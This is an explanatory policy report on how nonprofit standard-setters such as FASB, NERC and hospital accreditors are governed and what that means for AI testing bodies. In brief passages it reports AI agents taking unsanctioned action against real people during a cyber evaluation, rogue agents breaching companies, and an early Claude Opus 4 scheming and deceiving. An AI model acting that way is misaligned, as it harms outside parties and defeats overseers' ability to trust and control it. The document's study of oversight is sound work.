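# Governing Nonprofit Standard-Setters: Lessons from FASB, NERC and Hospital Accreditors for AI Testing Bodies

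## Three private bodies with public power, and the AI testers that resemble them

In the United States, private nonprofits write or apply many of the technical rules that companies and institutions have to follow. An organization that writes such rules is a standard-setting body, and the firms or institutions it binds or inspects are its members, even if they never formally join. Three of these nonprofits with long records are the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for American companies; the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces rules for the power grid; and the Joint Commission, which inspects hospitals.

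People who want independent testing of advanced AI models often look to bodies like these as a template. For example, *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), called the system for checking company accounts "an obvious referent for AI assurance."

### Accounts, the grid and hospitals

Before FASB was created in 1973, the Accounting Principles Board set accounting rules. Its members were volunteers with full-time jobs in accounting practice or industry, which raised doubts about whether they could rule against their own employers and clients. A study group under Francis Wheat, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed replacing it with a board of seven full-time, paid members. A new parent organization, the Financial Accounting Foundation, would raise the money, appoint the members and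 review their performance. The SEC, the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, endorsed the plan and announced in December 1973 that it would keep looking to the private sector for accounting principles, as the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* recounts. Congress did not acknowledge the arrangement in statute until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

FASB decides questions such as when a company may count a sale as revenue and whether stock options for staff are an expense. Its rules bind American companies that sell securities to the public, and many private firms follow them because their lenders insist. FASB does not itself punish a company that departs from the rules, but the company will struggle to get a clean opinion from its auditor. The SEC presumes such accounts are misleading and can make the company restate them or take it to court.

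The electricity industry set up NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout cut off about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. For nearly four decades its rules were voluntary, and a utility that ignored them risked little more than disapproval from neighboring utilities. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. An alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room had failed without the operators noticing, and the outages spread until about 50 million people had lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that the companies involved had broken several of NERC's rules, so having at least some of the right rules had not been enough to prevent the blackout.

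Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which provided for one organization to write and enforce mandatory standards, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. They cover matters such as tree-trimming near lines, control-room staff training and the security of control computers, and they bind the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid. The 2005 law capped fines for violations at $1 million per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. In 2019, one group of utilities settled 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards for $10 million.

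Hospital inspection began with the American College of Surgeons, which drew up a minimum standard for hospitals in 1917. In its first round of inspections, only 89 of 692 hospitals passed. In 1951 the College joined with associations of physicians and hospitals to found what is now the Joint Commission. The Commission's inspectors check areas such as infection control, drug handling and fire safety. Hospitals that satisfy them receive accreditation, which is a private body's finding, after inspection, that an institution meets its standards.

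Joint Commission accreditation is formally voluntary for hospitals. But when Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, in 1965, it provided that accredited hospitals would count as meeting nearly all of the program's conditions. Under this arrangement, called deemed status, Medicare accepts the private accreditation in place of a government inspection. Few hospitals can do without Medicare's money, and accreditation became one of the main ways to qualify for it. Medicare has since approved rival accreditors too. A hospital that does badly first gets time to fix its problems. If it loses accreditation altogether, it loses deemed status, and state inspectors take over. Medicare can then cut off payment based on what they find.

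Two other American bodies make useful contrasts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, who are brokers. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the SEC since 1939, merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed member firms. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business for life.

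The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does something similar for auditors, but Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It is a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. The SEC approves its rules and budget, as NTIA notes.

### Expertise and capture

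All five bodies have difficulty finding independent experts, because most people who know enough to write good rules work, or recently worked, for the firms those rules bind. Someone who has never run a control room will probably write a bad rule for control rooms. FASB's full-time members were, as intended, more independent than the earlier volunteers. Even so, by the SEC Historical Society's count, 18 of the 43 people who had served on the board up to mid-2012, and all but one of its chairmen, had come directly from public accounting firms.

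Before 2002, FASB was funded by publication sales and contributions, and most of the contributions came from public accountants. Data and cooperation matter just as much as funding. NERC cannot determine why a line failed unless the utility hands over its logs, and an inspector who spends a few days in a hospital sees much of it through the hospital's own records.

This dependence can lead to capture, in which a body serves those it oversees instead of the public it was set up to protect. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of the idea in 1971, arguing that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep competitors out. Even without bribes, staff can come to favor the industry while believing they are acting properly, if they expect their next job to be there or have heard only its side of a technical argument.

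From outside, it can be hard to distinguish honest reliance on industry expertise from serving the industry's interests. Suppose utility engineers warn NERC that a proposed setting for protective equipment would shut down healthy lines. NERC protects the public by listening to them if they are right, but it protects the utilities if the setting is merely expensive and the engineers call it dangerous. In both cases, outsiders see that the industry asked for a weaker rule and got it.

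An onlooker can ask whether anyone without a stake in the answer was able to check the engineers' claim, and whether NERC ever rules against its members when the evidence goes against them. A single decision is weak evidence either way. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss require evidence that the industry deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest. A body could serve the public badly for years without meeting that test, but under a looser one, every regulator that hires people who know the subject would count as captured.

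This dependence on industry is greater in AI. An accounting rule-maker can draw on professors, investors and auditors from many firms, and anyone can read a published balance sheet. But only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and much of what there is to know about an unreleased model is known only inside the company that made it. Government is not well placed to supply this knowledge. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of such models or judging whether the developers' precautions are adequate.

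That argument supports using private expertise, but it does not show that private bodies should have the last word. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, draws the opposite lesson from financial regulation, that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

### Who tests frontier AI now

No organization has the authority over AI that NERC has over the grid. AI developers run most evaluations themselves. These are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers have the most access to their models, and everyone else sees only what they allow. They can examine successive versions of a model during training, read its written reasoning, switch off its safeguards and study how it behaves when their own staff use it. They also choose the tests, decide what counts as a worrying result and select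 what to publish, usually in a system card, a document released with the model.

The main tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

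CAISI has good access to developers' models, though that access may not last. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators need these versions because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and seeing only the refusal tells them little about that ability.

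All of this depends on the developers' consent. NIST's official account of the center's mandate, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes "voluntary agreements" with them. The mandate also has the center guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a duty that fits poorly with the role of a neutral tester.

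CAISI is also small and unsettled. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could mute findings the industry dislikes, while others think closeness to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

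A second federal route opened in June 2026 with an executive order on the hacking abilities of AI models. Under the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross its threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. The director controls both the standard and the verdict, and the Federation objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

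Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up by the government in 2023, is the better-funded public tester. It has published evaluations of named models from OpenAI and Anthropic through 2026. It has also had to disclose that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation, which shows that a testing body can itself cause harm.

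AISI's access has no more legal force than CAISI's. The British technology ministry's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models for 36 months, but the agreement is voluntary and not legally binding. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Outsiders cannot easily find out how well these arrangements work in practice. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on such access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

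*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had since reversed itself. If that is right, AISI's access to unreleased American models depends on the goodwill of both the companies and a foreign government. A utility that refused NERC the data it needs to check compliance would be breaking federal rules, whereas a developer can turn AISI away without breaking any.

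The private testers depend on invitations too. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations fund it, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of free computing credit from them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluation reports, 12 of which came out of partnerships with a developer. The other three, marked as having no company involvement, all concern models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore examine Chinese open models as closely as they like without permission, but they cannot test the strongest American models until the developers grant access or put them on sale.

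METR got its deepest access so far in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' step-by-step reasoning and review non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. The companies approved which of that evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over its report, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary.

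Apollo Research, a London group founded in 2023, focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It too has tested models before release at developers' invitation. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because that version schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version, but it was not obliged to ask for the advice, follow it or make it public.

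The European Union is the main exception to this reliance on goodwill, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

The question of who should do this work became urgent in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that rogue AI agents had breached several companies and that the White House settled weeks later on voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. By July the administration was already considering an independent watchdog modeled on FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that design choices already under way would decide whether such a regulator could work.

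## Choosing which jobs the body does and whether it has rivals

An organization that oversees an industry can do four jobs: write standards, test firms against them, certify those that pass, and punish those that fail. Certifying means publicly vouching that a firm has passed, so that others can rely on the result. Accounting, the power grid and hospitals each divide these jobs differently, but people who talk about a single AI watchdog tend to bundle them together.

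| Field | Writes the standards | Tests against them | Certifies | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | FASB | The audit firm each company hires; the PCAOB inspects the audit firms | The audit firm, in a signed opinion | The SEC; the PCAOB disciplines auditors |
| Power grid | NERC, subject to FERC's approval | Six regional entities, which NERC supervises | No general certificate; NERC certifies some grid operators before they start work | Regional entities and NERC, subject to FERC's review |
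| Hospitals | The accreditor, on top of Medicare's minimum conditions | The accreditor | The accreditor | The accreditor can withdraw accreditation; only Medicare can stop its payments |

The work is spread most widely in accounting, where FASB only writes the rules. NERC is close to the other extreme, because it and its regional entities (private bodies that each cover one part of the continent) write the rules, check compliance and set fines. A hospital accreditor does three of the jobs and leaves the heaviest penalty to Medicare.

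### What goes wrong when one body does two jobs

A body that both writes standards and tests whether organizations meet them has a reason to avoid standards that are hard to test. For example, an inspector can count a hospital's fire doors in an afternoon, but finding out whether its nurses would speak up about a surgeon's mistake takes much longer, and the answer is open to argument.

China's standard for generative AI requires a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, according to Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Anyone can verify those numbers, but nobody yet knows how they affect the quality of the systems. Speakers at a February 2026 workshop in Paris had a similar complaint about AI testing in general, according to Fathom's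 *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. They said that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while failures in real use can emerge over conversations of hundreds of turns.

Separating rule-writing from testing also has a drawback, because people who never run a test are slow to learn which of their rules don't work. This matters more in AI than in accounting because AI testers are still inventing the tests.

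A tester that also sells certificates has a more familiar problem. Its clients want to pass, and it will lose clients if it fails too many of them. This matters even if the tester isn't corrupt, because it may give clients the benefit of the doubt in close cases year after year.

Giving a tester the power to punish firms makes them hide things from it. The four AI companies that showed METR non-public evidence would probably have shown it less if METR could have fined them for what it found. NERC partly addresses this by being more lenient with utilities that report their own violations. But firms can ignore a tester if no one can punish them for doing so, as Anthropic could have ignored Apollo Research's advice about Claude Opus 4.

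The last risky pairing is writing rules and punishing those who break them, because a body that does both can leave a rule vague and decide afterwards what it meant. The US government's classified test of AI hacking abilities has a version of this problem.

### The case for competing verifiers

Few people want rival bodies writing accounting rules, because investors can compare two companies' accounts when both follow FASB's rules. The case for a single rulebook is even stronger for the grid, since a utility that picked laxer rules could black out its neighbors. The main disagreement is over who should do the testing and whether the firms being tested should get to choose their tester.

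The fullest case for choice comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which any such scheme would cover. They first made it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), arguing that governments lack the technical skill to turn broad goals into tests and keep those tests current. Industry standards groups have the skill but don't answer to voters. This lack of accountability was harmless when engineers were agreeing on screw threads, or that steam boilers should not explode, but it is much less acceptable when they are deciding what counts as unfair treatment by an algorithm.

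Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company in the field would have to hire one, and could switch to another. Each regulator would work out its own detailed requirements, monitor its clients and fine them if necessary.

Hadfield and Clark want the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because any regulator that misses the government's target should lose its license. A regulator that found a cheaper way to meet the target would win clients, which would give investors a reason to fund testing tools, as they already fund AI models. The government would also have less to oversee, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have an interest in exposing rivals that cheat.

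Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A government commission would license private bodies, and developers could opt in to certification by one of them, with an audit every year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, but would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball wants several bodies so that they can try different methods, keep each other's costs down and specialize, for example in models whose weights anyone can download.

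The two plans divide the jobs differently. Hadfield and Clark keep the choice of goals with government. Ball's private bodies do all four jobs: they write the standards, run the tests, issue the certificates and can take away a developer's legal protection. His commission would review their technical competence and could revoke their licenses, but it would have no broad power to make rules. The nonprofit Fathom promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government would license to check AI developers against public safety goals. Fathom puts more weight on separating the jobs, and in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are three different entities.

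One objection to letting clients choose their examiner is that they will choose an easy one. Ball's answer is that if the commission revokes a private body's license, all of that body's clients should lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose two developers sign up with the laxest body, and one releases a badly checked model that does great harm. If the commission then revokes the body's license, the other developer loses its protection too, so both have a reason to avoid that body from the start.

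This would probably deter some developers. But it only works if they believe the commission would go through with revocation, and the more big developers a lax body signs up, the more revocation would hurt everyone, including the government. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, to be used only for serious misconduct. It also comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

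### What happened when checkers competed

Cars in New York State have to pass an emissions test, and private garages do the testing. The state fixes the price, so garages can't compete on that, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. Most of them also do repairs and servicing, and a loyal customer is worth far more to them than the test fee.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million of these tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Each extra rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, they estimate that one more rival leads a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should fail. The first rival had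 roughly three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

Neighborhoods with many garages could differ from those with few in other ways, so the researchers looked for cases where competition should have little or no effect. Some facilities test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's trucks, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and having more garages nearby made no clear difference to their cars' results either.

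The most telling evidence of cheating comes from comparing older and newer cars. A mechanic can wipe a car's stored fault codes before the test, but the car's computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had little effect on the newer ones, a pattern that genuine differences between neighborhoods can't easily explain.

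Garages with more rivals were more lenient even though New York actively policed them. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

Credit rating is closer to AI testing, because a few large organizations do the checking and the judgments are difficult. A rating is an estimate, for investors, of how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company that issues the bonds normally pays for it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly from the late 1990s. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from fewer than one in ten in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

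*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares the two older agencies' ratings across industries where Fitch grew at different rates between 1995 and 2006. Their ratings rose where Fitch's share grew. A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) went with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine when each firm was compared only with itself over time. The ratings also became less informative. Their link to bond prices was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large share than where it had a small one.

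Firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was large. These figures come from one version of the test, but they bear on the purpose of a rating, which is to tell risky firms from safe ones.

Becker and Milbourn think competition made ratings less careful by weakening the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations, not by letting companies shop around. Careful ratings cost money now and bring in business later, so agencies have less reason to be careful when they expect a third agency to take some of that business. Companies could not escape a harsh rating by going to Fitch, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate practically every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. If Becker and Milbourn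 are right, competing AI verifiers would face a harder problem than shopping, because stopping clients from switching would not fix it.

Researchers disagree about how much of this Fitch caused. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch simply grew faster in booming industries, and they got similar results using only the growth that Fitch's 1995 position would have predicted. But Fitch was not randomly assigned to industries, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the same measure to try to control for that problem.

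Some evidence favors competition. Becker and Milbourn mention a study of insurers' ratings, which found that the arrival of a second agency improved their content. They also cite work that found competition helps among stock analysts. Analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their advice, and they make short-term predictions, so their mistakes show up quickly, whereas it may take 10 or 20 years to learn whether a bond rating was right.

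Hospitals can also choose their accreditor. In fiscal year 2015, about 3,500 hospitals, 89% of the total, qualified for Medicare through private accreditation. The Joint Commission accredits most of them, but it has rivals such as DNV, a Norwegian-based company that Medicare approved in 2008. DNV inspects hospitals every year, while the Joint Commission normally does so at least once every three years. Competition therefore brought in a different approach to inspection, as Hadfield and Clark would hope.

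It is much harder to tell whether this made inspection any tougher. Hospitals pick their accreditor, so an accreditor that finds fewer faults may have gentler inspectors or better hospitals. Hospital accreditation has no equivalent of New York's fleet garages to separate the two explanations.

Losing the license has not always been much of a threat, either. Congress wrote the Joint Commission's status into the Medicare law, which left the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, with less control over the largest accreditor than over the smaller ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, argued for giving CMS stronger powers in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). A 2008 law then put the Joint Commission under the same rules as its rivals.

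Medicare is still tightening its oversight of accreditors. In June 2026 it published a rule that takes effect a year later. According to GAO's summary, the rule sets consistent standards and processes for accreditors and addresses their conflicts of interest. Hospitals can still choose their accreditor, but Medicare evidently doesn't trust competition to keep accreditors strict.

### Which jobs an AI tester should refuse

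A public authority, not the organization that tests frontier AI, should decide how much danger the public has to accept. An expert can estimate how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, but how much help is too much is a political question. The tester can still write the test methods, since it knows best which ones work, but others should be able to see and criticize them.

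It should also refuse to sell certificates. A published report of what the testers tried, found and could not rule out is harder to distort than a pass. If a court, an insurer or a regulator needs a yes or a no, the public authority can give one based on that report. This matters most under a plan like Ball's, where the certificate protects the developer from lawsuits. That protection could be worth far more to a developer than any testing fee, so the pressure on the tester would be greater too.

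The testing body should also leave punishment to government, but it needs a duty to report serious findings to an agency that can act on them. Otherwise it will have to rely on developers to take its advice. Developers would be somewhat less open with a tester that reports to an enforcer. That seems worth accepting for the gravest findings, but much less so for minor ones.

### When rivalry would make testing stricter

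Rivalry between AI testers could still do some good, but the evidence suggests it would need conditions that do not hold today.

A developer whose model fails must not be able to take it to another tester without disclosing the failure. Accounting has a mild version of this safeguard, which requires a public company that changes auditors to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor. The electric grid has a stronger one. Six regional entities inspect utilities, and a utility's location generally determines which one it gets, so it has very little choice of inspector. An AI scheme could do the same by letting a public authority assign testers to models. Evidence from New York's fleet garages suggests that this would remove much of the testers' temptation to be lenient, though evidence from credit ratings suggests that some would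 remain.

Someone also has to be able to tell whether the testing is any good. Hadfield and Clark's plan looks strongest for self-driving cars, where a government can count crashes and compare one regulator's clients with another's. It looks much weaker for rare catastrophes. In their own example, private testers would check whether models help people make biological weapons, and an expert group would license the testers that give "high confidence" that a model is safe. The group would have to judge the testers' methods, because attacks are too rare to compare results. If quality is that hard to see, testers who compete on price can save money by testing less thoroughly, and it may be years before anyone notices.

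Tight rules would limit this, as they did for New York's newer cars. But the point of having rivals is to let them try new methods, and that freedom also lets them make their tests easier. It may be possible to allow new methods but also require every tester to run a common set of tests, so that a lenient tester stands out.

Competition also depends on the number of clients. Hadfield and Clark admit that a competitive market is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a given kind of AI. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such markets mathematically, leaves open whether to count a wide range of AI companies or only the select few that build general-purpose systems. Only a few companies build frontier models. A tester with two clients loses half its business when one leaves, and a government with only two licensed testers will hesitate to close either. New York could revoke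 66 licenses in a year because it had thousands of other garages. Fathom expects competition among verifiers to produce a "race to the top", but it concedes that the market has not yet materialized at scale and that investors are hesitant.

Specialization looks better than head-to-head competition. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms are not prone to misconduct if the firms respond to newcomers by moving into niches. AI testing has started to specialize, with Apollo Research concentrating on scheming and METR on loss of control. If a developer needed a report from a specialist in each major danger, it could less easily pressure testers by threatening to switch to a rival. A public authority could also occasionally send two testers to the same model and publish both reports. If one tester missed something the other found, its reputation would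 suffer within weeks instead of after a disaster.

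## Choosing the board and who can remove it

The board of an AI testing body will hire its executives and decide its hardest cases, whatever jobs the body takes on. A developer that helps choose the board may have less need to persuade the testers. The American bodies differ widely in how much say they give the firms they oversee in choosing the board.

| Body | Who sits on the board | Who chooses them |
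|---|---|---|
| FASB | Seven full-time members | The trustees of its parent foundation |
| Financial Accounting Foundation | 14 to 18 trustees | The sitting trustees |
| NERC | Ten independent trustees and NERC's president | A committee of NERC's members elects the ten; the board elects the president |
| FINRA | 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive | The board appoints the public governors and three of the industry ones; brokerage firms elect the other seven |
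| Joint Commission | 13 people from professional associations, seven public or at-large members and the chief executive | Five associations fill the 13 seats |

### One board to appoint and another to decide

FASB has a two-tier structure in which the trustees of its parent foundation appoint its members and raise funds. Under FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011), the Foundation delegates all its authority over company accounting standards to FASB. The trustees therefore choose who votes on issues such as the treatment of stock options, but cannot vote on them.

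Under this arrangement, the people who write the rules don't have to ask companies for money. It also keeps accountants from dominating the appointments. Most trustees must have no association with a public accounting firm, and only three are auditors, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*.

Ordinary FASB members can serve two five-year terms, while the chair serves a single seven-year term (Lugo, *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress*). The next chair, Hillary Salo, takes over on July 1, 2027 (Cohn 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*), and her term will run until June 2034. Members who want a second term have some reason to please the trustees toward the end of their first, a pressure the chair doesn't face because the chair can't be reappointed. But under the 2011 rules the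 chair serves at the trustees' pleasure, so they can still remove the chair before the term ends.

FASB accepts board members from the industry but makes them leave their jobs first. The current chair, Richard Jones, spent more than 30 years at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, and Salo was an audit partner at KPMG before she became FASB's technical director. Another member, Frederick Cannon, is an economist and financial analyst whose second term runs to 2031, according to The Accountant. For a seat that opens in July 2027, the trustees asked for someone with experience preparing a company's accounts, such as a former finance chief. In November 2026 they appointed a Disney executive, as Umesh (2026) reported in *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*.

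### How outside groups lost their hold on the trustees

The trustees were once closer to the industry than they are now. Eight organizations with an interest in accounting used to nominate trustees. In 1996 the chair of the SEC, Arthur Levitt, told the Financial Accounting Foundation that most of its trustees should have strong public service backgrounds and be free of conflicts of interest. According to the Foundation's *From the President's Desk*, the trustees responded by adding seats for the public and users of financial statements, and cutting seats for companies and auditors.

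*Parent votes to hike independence* describes how the trustees later changed the Foundation's bylaws, during a wider push for independent auditors and company directors, to make their own appointments more independent of the eight groups. In 2008, according to The Accountant, they invited a wider range of organizations to nominate candidates and replaced trustees' three-year terms with single five-year terms. The Financial Accounting Foundation (2026) issued a public call for nominations when it last sought trustees. A committee oversees recruitment, and the sitting trustees make the appointments.

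No accounting firm or trade group now controls a seat. But the trustees choose their own successors, so any blind spot they came to share could last for years.

The trustees also control the size of FASB. In February 2008 they voted to cut the board from seven members to five, effective that July, and to let the chair set its agenda, which had previously required a majority vote. Eleven of the 13 trustees, the minimum needed to change the bylaws, backed the smaller board. According to *Can Bob Herz Make the Trains Run on Time* (2008), they hoped for a leaner standard-setter at a time when some people thought international accounting rules might make FASB redundant. With five members, a chair needed to persuade only two colleagues, instead of three, to form a majority.

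The cut in seats did not last, and by February 2011 FASB's rules again described a full board of seven. But overseers who can add or remove seats can shift a board's majority without dismissing anyone, so an AI testing body should fix the number of seats in its charter and make that number hard to change.

### Whether members' careers shape their rules

The mix of backgrounds on a board matters mainly if former auditors and former bankers would write different rules. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna (2013) tested this by comparing the backgrounds of FASB members and SEC commissioners with the standards FASB proposed.

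Allen and Ramanna looked at two qualities that accountants want in a number. A reliable number is one that other people can check, and a relevant one helps an investor make a decision. The two qualities often conflict. Anyone can verify what a company paid for a building in 1990, but an estimate of its price today is more useful and easier to fudge. They judged how each proposal would affect these qualities by using the letters that the largest audit firms had sent FASB about it.

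FASB members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that gave up reliability for relevance, partly because they tended to favor fair value, which records an asset at roughly its current sale price. The results held when any one standard-setter was left out. Members affiliated with the Democratic Party showed the opposite pattern, but only when the analysis left out financial-services background.

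The study's sample is small, because FASB has had only a few dozen members and few of them came from finance. The trustees did not pick members at random, and they may have appointed people from finance because fair value was already gaining support. The ratings came from the letters of audit firms, which had their own reasons to dislike numbers that are hard to check, since investors can sue them when those numbers turn out wrong. A preference for fair value is also not necessarily a favor to banks, because many investors wanted it too. The study is therefore decent evidence that people bring their old profession's outlook with them, but it does little to show that they serve their old employers.

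### Independent trustees whom the industry elects

NERC bars anyone who works for a utility or another company subject to its standards from serving as an independent trustee. But the industry has most of the votes in elections for these trustees. NERC's *Petition for Approval of the Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) sets out the process.

Each year NERC's board appoints a nominating committee. An independent trustee who is not up for re-election chairs it, and at least three of its members come from the Member Representatives Committee. Each candidate it proposes needs the votes of two-thirds of the Member Representatives Committee. If a candidate falls short, the nominating committee has to propose someone else.

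The Member Representatives Committee has 24 voting seats, plus any that NERC adds to give Canada its share. Ten groups of members, called sectors, have two seats each, state governments have two, and the committee's chair and vice chair have one each. Eight of the sectors produce, carry, sell or coordinate the supply of electricity, and the other two represent large and small customers. The eight industry sectors therefore have 16 of the 24 votes, the two-thirds needed to elect a trustee. They can do so without support from customers or state governments, who together have six votes and would need nine to block a candidate.

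The members can reject candidates and suggest names to the nominating committee, but they cannot put their own candidates on the ballot. This makes it hard for them to get someone who favors the industry onto the board.

Committee members have more power over trustees who want to stay. Terms last three years, and a trustee who seeks another needs the votes of two-thirds of the committee again. If a trustee had backed an expensive standard for protecting power plants from cold weather, nine unhappy committee members could block that trustee's re-election. They might not need to vote, because a trustee who expected to lose could quietly decide not to stand. Outsiders would have trouble telling how often this happens.

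The members could not take over the board quickly, though, because about a third of the independent trustees come up for election each year. Replacing a majority would take at least two annual elections, and the nominating committee would still have to nominate the replacements. Members can also rewrite the bylaws without the board's agreement if two-thirds of the sectors vote for it, but FERC has to approve the changes. The bylaws' article on the board mentions removal as one way a seat can become vacant, but gives no procedure for it.

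Two smaller NERC rules are worth copying. The chair must be an independent trustee, and nobody who has sold reliability-related products or services to the industry in the past year can join the small-customer sector, which makes it harder for suppliers to pose as customers.

### Professional associations with most of the seats

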